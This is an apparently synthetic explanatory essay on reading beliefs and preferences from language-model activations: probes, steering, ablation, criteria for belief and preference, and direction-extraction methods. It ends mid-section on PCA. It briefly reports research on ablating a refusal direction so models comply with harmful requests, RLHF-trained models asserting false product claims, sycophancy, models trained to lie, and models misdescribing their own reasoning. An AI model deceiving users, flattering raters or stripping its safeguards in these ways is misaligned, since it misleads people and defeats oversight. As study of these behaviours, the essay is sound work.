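# Extracting and comparing belief and preference representations in language model activations

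## What activations are and what it means to read a belief or preference from them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It produces answers, essays and code by repeatedly picking a next word and adding it to the text. Between input and output, the model computes activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post from the company behind the Claude models, describes as "long lists of numbers". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, search activations for signs of what a model treats as true and which options it favours. They usually look for a direction, which is a way to calculate a single score from an activation so that the score rises with, for example, the truth of a statement or the appeal of a task.

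Researchers look for beliefs and preferences with nearly the same tools, so they can investigate whether a model represents the two separately or along a shared direction. The same mistakes can therefore affect both searches. Many of these mistakes come from leaving out a comparison, because a score that tracks truth in one set of sentences may be tracking something else that correlates with truth in that set.

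### One sentence through a transformer

The language models in this literature are transformers, a type of neural network. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain how one works in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The text is first split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token. Each token gets a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers that the model learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so even this four-word prompt would produce over half a million numbers across the layers.

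Each layer does two jobs. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. At "Orleans" it can bring in information from "New", so that the vector there comes to reflect the city in Louisiana and not the one in France. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

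$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Researchers can therefore read the total after any layer or add a vector to it.

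After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's vector and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. Only the vector at the last position, here "in", can draw on the whole prompt, so the position researchers read from matters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for instance, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues read the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn, when the model has processed the whole task.

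### Directions, projections and probes

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the main ideas. If a model's activation for each statement were just two numbers, each statement could be plotted as a dot on a graph. Herrmann and Levinstein use a toy example of this kind, with true statements in blue and false ones in red. If the blue dots cluster towards the upper right and the red dots towards the lower left, an arrow from the red cluster to the blue cluster is a direction, in this case a candidate truth direction.

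Projecting a dot onto the arrow means dropping a perpendicular from the dot to the arrow's line and measuring how far along the line it lands. If the arrow is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one, then the activation $(2, 1)$ has the readout $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$, and the activation $(-1, -0.5)$ has the readout $-1.0$. With 4,096 numbers, the calculation is the same but the sum is longer. Moving a dot at right angles to the arrow doesn't change its readout, so the readout leaves out nearly everything else in the activation.

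Sometimes one arrow is not enough, and a subspace is needed. Two arrows that point different ways in a three-dimensional room span a flat sheet, and a subspace is the equivalent of that sheet in any number of dimensions. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, often works within a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

A linear probe learns a direction from examples. Researchers collect activations with known labels and fit the formula $\hat{y} = w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ the learned direction, $b$ a constant and $\hat{y}$ the probe's output. For true and false statements, the probe draws a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and $w$ is perpendicular to that boundary. Gilg and colleagues fit the same formula to a graded quantity, how strongly a model favours a task. The probe takes only the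 activation as input, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

With 4,096 numbers per activation and only a few hundred examples, some direction will fit almost any labels, even random ones. So researchers test a probe on held-out examples, which they didn't use to fit it. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit their probe, 1,000 to choose a setting that guards against overfitting, and another 1,000 for the test.

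Success on held-out examples shows that a probe can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the basic weakness of probing. Researchers therefore also intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha u$, and check whether the output changes. On the graph paper, this moves every dot the same distance along the arrow. In ablation, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along the direction, $x' = x - (x \cdot u)u$, and check what the model no longer does. This moves every dot onto a line at right angles to the arrow. In the primer's steering example, subtracting a sentiment direction can make a model produce text of the opposite sentiment. In its ablation example, removing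 a "refusal direction" gets safety-trained models to comply with harmful instructions that they would otherwise refuse.

All of this assumes that the property lies along a straight line. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) states this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness and political ideology, but adds that it may not hold for every concept, layer or model. If the activations lay around a ring, for example, no single direction would put them in order. Steering along a straight line has less predictable effects in such cases. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that output changes more smoothly when the intervention follows the curve.

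Contamination is probably the more common problem. Models seem to represent more features in an activation than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions for those features overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction found from limited data may also pick up other factors that co-occur in the dataset. Suppose the true statements were mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about animals. The direction would then point partly from animals to cities, and testing it on held-out examples from the same dataset would not reveal the error.

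### Post-training and personas

Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make the right token slightly more probable each time. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires modelling characters. In one of their examples, a Claude model that had only been pre-trained completes a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story well, the model needs some representation of what each character believes and wants. A character that a model plays in this way is a persona.

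Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a product. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly, usually with the help of a second model that predicts the ratings. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, which becomes the default. They distinguish the Assistant from the underlying network and are more comfortable attributing beliefs and goals to the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete their picture is.

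Activations partly reflect which character a model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main axis along which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters such as a bard or a ghost to jobs such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant very close to the consultant end. In conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or when users questioned the model about its own processes, the activations drifted away from the Assistant end, and the models sometimes produced bizarre or harmful replies. A belief or preference read from activations might therefore be constant across characters, or it might belong only to the character the model is playing.

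### Why researchers look inside instead of asking

Asking a model what it believes or prefers is much easier than reading its activations, but the answer is generated text, as open to role play and the effects of training as any other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious just as well as one that denies it. Even a correct self-description may involve no self-inspection. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may describe itself as a transformer simply because its training included that answer.

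Models' explanations of particular decisions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds two numbers, one internal pathway estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several other studies in which models' explanations systematically left out the factors behind their decisions.

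Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured the mismatch between models' self-ratings and probe readouts. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and, at every turn, asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. They then compared each rating with a probe for the same state. Among cases with a clear positive link, the probe's readout before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the readout after the question explained nearly 14%. Asking the question shifted the readout by about three standard deviations, as did asking an unrelated question about the length of the previous reply. The probes picked up something relevant, since steering along them changed the models' replies in the expected way for every model and every state. The ratings matched the earlier readout no better in larger models,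 up to the largest tested, which had 27 billion parameters.

When people's answers are unreliable, researchers can offer them money. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. But researchers with a model's weights have access that nobody has to a human brain. They can record every number at every layer, change any of them, and rerun the model from exactly the same starting state. They still have to work out what the numbers mean, because the numbers are unlabeled and the strategies that models learn "arrive inscrutable to us", as Anthropic puts it.

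### Truth, output, internal state and approval

In this field, it is easy to confuse what is true, what the model outputs, what its internal state tracks, and what human raters prefer, because these often coincide in ordinary use. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate them with an experiment in which an AI shopping assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The experimenters set the facts by controlling whether the assistant's private information lists the feature as present in the cheapest item, lists it as absent, or leaves the entry blank. The output is the assistant's claim to the customer. To estimate the model's internal belief, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question and measured the probability it assigned to each option. Rater preference corresponds to customer satisfaction, which the training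 rewards.

When its information ruled the feature out, Llama-3-8B still claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When it had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The estimated beliefs did not degrade in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The name "internal belief" overstates what they measured, though, because they used output probabilities under a different question and no activations.

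In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared scores based on activations with scores based on output probabilities. They took about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models, and measured how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe on the models' internal states beat every output-probability score, by 40% on average in relative terms, although the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Part of the gap may be due to the probe's training, since it learned to recognize correct answers from about 2,000 further questions and the output scores had no such help.

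Raters' approval shapes a model's output, and raters do not approve only of what is true. An analysis by Sharma and colleagues, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on such ratings makes a model more agreeable when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones. A direction that tracks approval could therefore be mistaken for a truth direction on any dataset where raters happened to like the true answers. A rater's preference is also not the same as the model's. People may like cheerful answers about tax law, and the model may still pick a different task whenever it has the choice.

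### Belief and preference as functional roles

"Belief" and "preference" here name roles that an internal state can play. Herrmann and Levinstein treat a belief roughly as a tag, where the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and then uses the mark to work out its output. They also set stricter criteria for when such a state counts as a belief. Work on preference starts from behaviour, where a model reliably picks some tasks over others. Gilg and colleagues then look for an evaluative representation behind the choices, which represents how favourable something is to the model in its present context, as opposed to a descriptive feature of the thing itself. In their example, a model might represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive). If a model usually picked cold desserts, a probe could predict its choices quite well from coldness alone.

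Some critics reject even this modest talk of belief, arguing that a language model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training objective does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. This is a good reply, but it shows only that models could have states that play the role of belief. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they may not. Consciousness is a separate question. Gilg and colleagues study preferences partly out of concern for AI welfare, but they do not take their results to show that a model has experiences that feel good or bad.

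## Criteria for calling a representation a belief or a preference

A probe that uses a model's activations to sort true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for deciding whether a representation is a belief. Gilg and colleagues propose three conditions for deciding whether a direction represents a preference. Both proposals assume that a system trained to predict text could have beliefs or preferences, which some well-known critics deny.

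### The argument from next-token prediction

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes two versions of the critics' argument. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data "without any reference to meaning", like a "stochastic parrot". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a basic model only works out which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true. On this view, a model contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does. Saying that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech.

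The reply, as already mentioned, is that a training goal does not settle the means. Levinstein and Herrmann develop it with the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. It would be silly to conclude that she has no beliefs about companies because all she does is maximise profit, since she needs those beliefs to make the profit. Decision theory has a standard formula for this. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

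$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how probable the agent thinks each state of the world $s$ is, and $U(a,s)$ is how much she values the result of $a$ in that state. She cares only about utility, but she can't choose well without a decent $P$. In the same way, a model whose training rewards only good predictions might make better ones by keeping track of what is true.

A language model might also not track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which an organism does better by not learning about its surroundings. They also leave part of the objection unanswered, since a critic can still ask whether a model that tracks something like truth has any model of the world, or only a model of text. Answering that would take research on the hidden variables a model computes when making predictions.

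Shanahan also objects that nothing counts as a belief unless its holder can update beliefs in light of evidence. In the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann reject this requirement and add that models could meet it anyway. Training changes a model's weights, and new information in a prompt can change its internal states for the length of a conversation.

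Some of the remaining disagreement is about how much the word "belief" should imply. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a minimal notion of belief, which a model could satisfy without the experiences or the integration of a human mind. It treats belief in this sense as a real mental kind, not just a stipulated label. Herrmann and Levinstein require less, and would call a state a belief if doing so helps explain and predict what the model does.

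### Why bets and scoring rules do not carry over

Bets, as the previous section explained, fail because a model cannot collect the winnings. The other standard method is to ask people for a probability and pay them for accuracy. Under a rule called the Brier score, someone who announces probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If she really thinks the probability is $p$, she expects to receive

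$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2]$$

The derivative with respect to $x$ is $2(p-x)$, so the expected payment is highest for an honest report, $x=p$. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for saying 70% and only 70 cents for saying 100%. For a language model, the promise of payment is only text in the prompt.

Decision theorists can also work backwards from a person's choices to the beliefs and desires that would make sense of them. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that language models showed enough behaviour for this method or clearly had preferences. That doubt has since weakened. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) point out that researchers can observe the choices of agents that run code and send e-mails.

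Applying the scoring rule to a probe trained to give accurate probabilities doesn't help, because the penalty for errors then falls on the probe and not on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions just by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions and keeps buying the wrong shares. A probe could similarly extract the truth from a model without finding anything that the model treats as true.

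### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that researchers can read and that plays the role of belief in the model's processing. A representation can meet each of their four criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and they set no threshold for calling it a belief. The more fully it meets the criteria, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Requiring a perfect fit would be too strict, since people's beliefs are not perfectly consistent either.

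Accuracy means that the readout is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned. If the readout is a probability, it should score well under a rule like the Brier score. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a state that is usually wrong can't do that. However, a model trained only on the encyclopedia of an invented world might have an internal "true" tag that is consistent, works for every topic and guides every answer, but mostly marks falsehoods about the real world. The tag would meet the other three criteria and fail accuracy. This seems harsh when the model drew sensible conclusions from its evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a test of reasonableness might suit such models better. They prefer accuracy for ordinary models because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably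 believe after training on most of the internet.

Coherence requires consistent readouts. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" must get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence also requires the readouts to extend to combinations of claims. If a method works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should work for the two joined by "and". Theories of rational belief generally assume this kind of coherence, and without it nobody could say what the model believes, because the answer would depend on the wording. A representation could be accurate for simple statements on every topic, and guide the model's answers, but ignore the word "not". It would then mark "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as equally true. Probes that Amos Azaria and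 Tom Mitchell trained in 2023 were over 80% accurate on common facts, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences, where guessing would score about 50%.

Uniformity means that one method of reading a representation works across subjects. Researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, so a method they develop on known facts has to work on those questions too. If a model had one truth direction for arithmetic and another, at right angles to it, for geography, both could be accurate and coherent, and the model could rely on both, but neither would help researchers read its beliefs about chemistry. Uniformity is the hardest of the four criteria to defend as part of what belief is, since a person whose brain stored arithmetic and geography separately would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and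 Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement. Even a model with different directions for different subjects could count as uniform if researchers found a rule for locating the direction for each subject.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output, as one relies on a belief, because beliefs guide action. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. A representation that is accurate, coherent and uniform would still fail this criterion if no later layer used it.

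It is often unclear how changing a model's belief should change its output. If researchers edit the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But an honest model and a deceptive one benefit equally from true beliefs, even though they will write opposite things.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four criteria and found only moderate coherence. Other researchers use "belief" more loosely. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) attributes belief-like states to a model when features such as "Michael Jordan" and "plays basketball" persist across many tokens. Persistence shows that the model carries the information forward, but not that the information is accurate or coherent.

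### Whose beliefs?

The four criteria are easiest to apply to a single believer, but a model's training text comes from millions of people who disagree. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes how such text comes about using the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I\sim p(I\mid B,D), \qquad U\sim p(U\mid I)$$

Each writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, uses them to form an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces an utterance $U$ from that intention. The model receives only the utterances. Andreas claims that models still sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

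Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 single-author articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent view of its toy world, although it can imitate individual authors who have one.

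A representation might therefore be coherent within one character and incoherent across characters. Its measured accuracy can also depend on the character. A direction that tracks whatever the current character believes will look like a truth direction when the model plays a well-informed assistant, but will look inaccurate when it plays a conspiracy theorist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many of the probes failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

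Deliberate lies also make a model's beliefs hard to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 specially trained models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

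### Three conditions for preference

Gilg and colleagues show a model two tasks at a time, record which one it completes, and give each task a utility that fits those choices. Herrmann and Levinstein found behavioural evidence insufficient for attributing beliefs, but relying on it is less of a problem here because a preference is supposed to explain choices.

A direction can predict utilities because it is evaluative or because it is descriptive, like coldness in the earlier dessert example. The two can be distinguished by changing the evaluation while keeping the item the same. For example, ice cream no longer appeals to someone who has just fallen ill, even though it is still cold.

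Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for an evaluative representation. First, its readout must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts. Second, the readout for a task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, for instance after the prompt adds "you adore cheese". Third, steering along the representation's direction must change what the model chooses. They report that a direction in Gemma-3-27B meets all three conditions.

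Testing for tracking requires a further comparison, because adding a sentence about cheese also changes the text, and a probe that detects only subject matter might respond to that change. Gilg and colleagues therefore fit a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors and makes no choices. If the second probe's output shifted as much as the first's, the first probe's shift would be poor evidence of an evaluation.

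### What each list lacks

| | Belief (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Preference (Gilg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the readout should match | The facts, where the model should know them | The model's own choices |
| Consistency across related items | Coherence | No condition |
| Success across subjects | Uniformity | Part of prediction |
| Change when the underlying state changes | No condition | Tracking |
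| Effect on behaviour | Use | Control |

Unlike a belief, which can be wrong about facts outside the model, a preference has no outside standard to check it against. If the probe's readout favours a task that the model turns down, the probe may be faulty, or something else, such as the order of the options, may have determined the choice, and the three conditions alone aren't enough to tell which.

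The criteria for belief include no counterpart to tracking. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how beliefs should change over time but leave the question open, partly because the techniques for measuring such changes are new. A condition would be easy to state. For example, if the prompt says that someone has moved the cup from the table to the shelf, the readout for "the cup is on the table" should fall and the readout for "Paris is in France" should stay the same.

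Preference has no counterpart to coherence, and it is less obvious what one would be. The natural candidate is transitivity, which researchers have to test in the model's choices rather than in the readout. A model that prefers poetry to maths and maths to coding should prefer poetry to coding. A readout always satisfies this because it gives each task a single number. Even a model with circular choices would receive three utilities, though they would fit its choices badly. Researchers could also check that rewording a task leaves its readout unchanged, or that an even chance of two tasks gets a value halfway between them, as expected utility theory requires. The rule that "A and B" can never be more probable than A has no equivalent for preference, since many people like bread and butter together more than either one alone.

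### Three hard cases

A direction could track what share of people would say that a sentence is true. It would be accurate on settled facts and would work on any subject. It would also be coherent, because the shares obey the laws of probability exactly if everyone is consistent and has an opinion on every sentence. The model would probably use it all the time, since text records what people say and the direction would be very useful for predicting text. Only accuracy can rule it out as a representation of belief, and only on questions that most people get wrong.

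Questions that separate truth from popular opinion are hard to collect, because researchers need labels that nobody disputes. Levinstein and Herrmann found the sentence "Humans have five senses" in a dataset of scientific facts, although it is not clearly true. Where the labels follow popular opinion, a probe for popular opinion will score higher than a probe for truth. It is easier to detect when a supposed preference feature instead represents "most people would enjoy this". Telling a model that it hates cheese does not change how many people like cheese, so the feature would not change and would fail the tracking criterion.

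A feature for "this is a maths problem" is a poor candidate for a belief, because it would separate true statements from false ones only in a dataset whose maths statements happened to be mostly true. It is more easily mistaken for a preference. If a model likes maths, the feature will predict many of its choices, and it might also meet the control criterion, because making a task seem more mathematical could make the model choose it. However, the feature would do badly at ranking one maths problem against another, and a prompt that made the model dislike maths would reverse the choices without making the problems less mathematical. A weighted mixture of many descriptive features would be harder to distinguish from a preference, which is why the text-encoder comparison matters.

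Both lists exclude a representation that can be decoded but that the model doesn't use, one through its use criterion and the other through its control criterion. Intervening on the representation tests this, but the results can be hard to interpret. If an intervention has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or may have already used it at an earlier layer. For example, Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. If an intervention does have an effect, a large push may have moved the activation somewhere it never goes in normal operation. Gilg and colleagues also steered with a random direction of the same size, but this rules out only the possibility that any push of that size would have the same effect.

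### The case for behaviour

Friedman and Duede disagree with this whole approach. They think researchers should first establish what a model does across many kinds of conversation, and only then look for the mechanism. They borrow an example from neuroscience to argue that nobody would discover that flight exists by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

Their best argument concerns acceptance, which philosophers distinguish from belief. A climber may believe that a rope will hold but treat it as unsafe when deciding what to do, because her life depends on it. She accepts that it is unsafe without believing it. A state of acceptance can guide output, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Unlike belief, acceptance changes with the practical stakes, but a list of true and false sentences used to train a probe doesn't vary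 them. The objection is fair, but it is more a problem with the datasets than with probes. Researchers could raise the stakes in the prompt, keep the evidence the same and test whether the readout changes, much as Gilg and colleagues do when they change a model's evaluation of a task.

Friedman and Duede also cite the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's longer list of the marks of desire. Someone who desires a thing tends to act to bring it about, take pleasure in it, believe it is good, and notice information relevant to it. Gilg and colleagues' three conditions mostly cover the tendency to act, so a direction could meet them all and still lack much of what a human desire involves.

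Behaviour can also support a modest kind of belief without any look inside. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in what it says and does. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for such patterns by asking models from four families to choose between, for example, two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They then fitted the choices with

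$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing drug A, $d_f$ is A's lead on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. The logit function converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, deleting the formula's attribute from the prompt changed the choice 59% of the time, and deleting the named one changed it 36% of the time.

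Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief" and make only a weak claim for it. When they reordered a problem or asked it again, two answers to the same problem agreed about 73% of the time, which is well short of coherence. They also accept that their results do not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. It is unclear whether the weights are beliefs or preferences. Freedman and Toni prompted the models to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, so a heavy weight on safety could reflect a belief that safety matters most for that goal or a preference for safe drugs whatever the goal. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary either the goal or the facts while holding the other fixed.

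## Methods for extracting a direction

The usual methods for extracting a direction differ in the labels they need and in what they optimise, and they can return different directions from the same activations. A made-up example with two-number activations shows this. Two true statements have activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two false statements have activations (1,1) and (3,3).

### Difference in means

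The simplest method averages the activations for the true statements, averages those for the false ones, and subtracts:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

In the example, the average is (4,2) for the true statements and (2,2) for the false ones, so the direction is (2,0). The readouts along it are 6 and 10 for the true statements and 2 and 6 for the false ones. The true statement at (3,1) ties with the false one at (3,3), so no cut-off sorts all four correctly. The direction (1,−1) does allow one, because both true statements have a readout of 2 along it and both false ones have a readout of 0.

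Difference in means needs a yes-or-no label for each example and no training. It suits matched pairs, such as two sentences that differ in one word, because the subtraction cancels whatever the pair shares, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But any other difference between the two groups stays in the result. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences for six aspects of metacognition, roughly a model's monitoring of itself and its situation. The six vectors pointed mostly the same way because they all contained a strong signal that the prompt had changed. Logistic-style probes trained for the same aspects were almost perpendicular to one another. The two methods could therefore give opposite answers about whether two of these aspects share a direction.

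### Logistic probes

A logistic probe turns the readout into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top x_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It also needs yes-or-no labels $y_i$, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part is larger when the probe gives a low probability to the right answer. The second part is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. With a very small penalty, the probe's boundary is the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In the example, that boundary is perpendicular to (1,−1).

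The probe finds the direction (1,−1) because the true and false items both vary along the diagonal (1,1), which is unrelated to truth, and tilting away from the diagonal cancels that variation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, treat this tilt as a weakness. Suppose the true versions of the statements at (1,1) and (3,3) are at (3,1) and (5,3), respectively. Adding (2,0) then turns each false item into its true version. Adding (1,−1) moves each false item to a point that the probe scores as true, but not to its true version.

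Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw the general distinction between a direction that separates the two groups and one that translates an item from one group to the other. The two directions are the same only if no other feature overlaps with the one of interest. In the example, (1,−1) is better for classifying and (2,0) is better for intervening, so neither method is wrong.

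Marks and Tegmark's experiments fit this account. They trained difference-in-means and logistic regression probes on statements about cities, then steered LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction while it classified Spanish translations as true or false. The two probes had classified the translations about equally well, but steering along the difference in means moved the model's output on false statements 85% of the way to its usual output on true ones, compared with 33% for the logistic regression direction. The gap was smaller in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, where the figures were 81% and 61%.

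Multiplying the translating direction by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups, turns it into a separating direction. This correction is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. The matrix in the example has no inverse because all the variation within each group lies along a single diagonal line, but adding 0.1 to the matrix's diagonal entries makes it invertible and gives a direction proportional to (1.1,−1). Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data. On other data, the unrelated features may vary differently.

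A logistic probe can learn a direction that differs from the difference in means, but this flexibility can also make it do worse when the signal is weak. *PoolBench* (2026) found that logistic probes matched or beat difference in means on easy concepts but did worse on hard ones. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic probes were among the most accurate methods for sorting true statements from false ones, and small neural networks, which are more flexible, did worse.

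### Ridge regression

Preference researchers usually want to predict how much a model favours something, which calls for a numerical target. Gilg and colleagues use ridge regression, with utilities fitted to the model's choices as the targets $y_i$. It minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

If $X$ holds the activations and $y$ the targets, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is

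$$w = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

In the example, with targets of 1 for true and −1 for false, the solution is proportional to $(4+\alpha,\,-4)$. With no penalty ($\alpha=0$), this is the separating direction $(1,-1)$. With $\alpha=4$ it is $(2,-1)$, and with a very large penalty it is almost $(1,0)$, the difference in means. The regularisation setting therefore affects the extracted direction as well as how well the probe predicts.

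Ridge regression tends to fail when a few large gaps dominate the targets. If a model strongly avoids harmful requests and has only mild preferences among everything else, a direction for harmfulness could predict the utilities well overall but be little help in predicting whether the model prefers algebra to poetry.

### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most:

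$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1} \sum_i \big(v^\top(x_i-\mu)\big)^2$$

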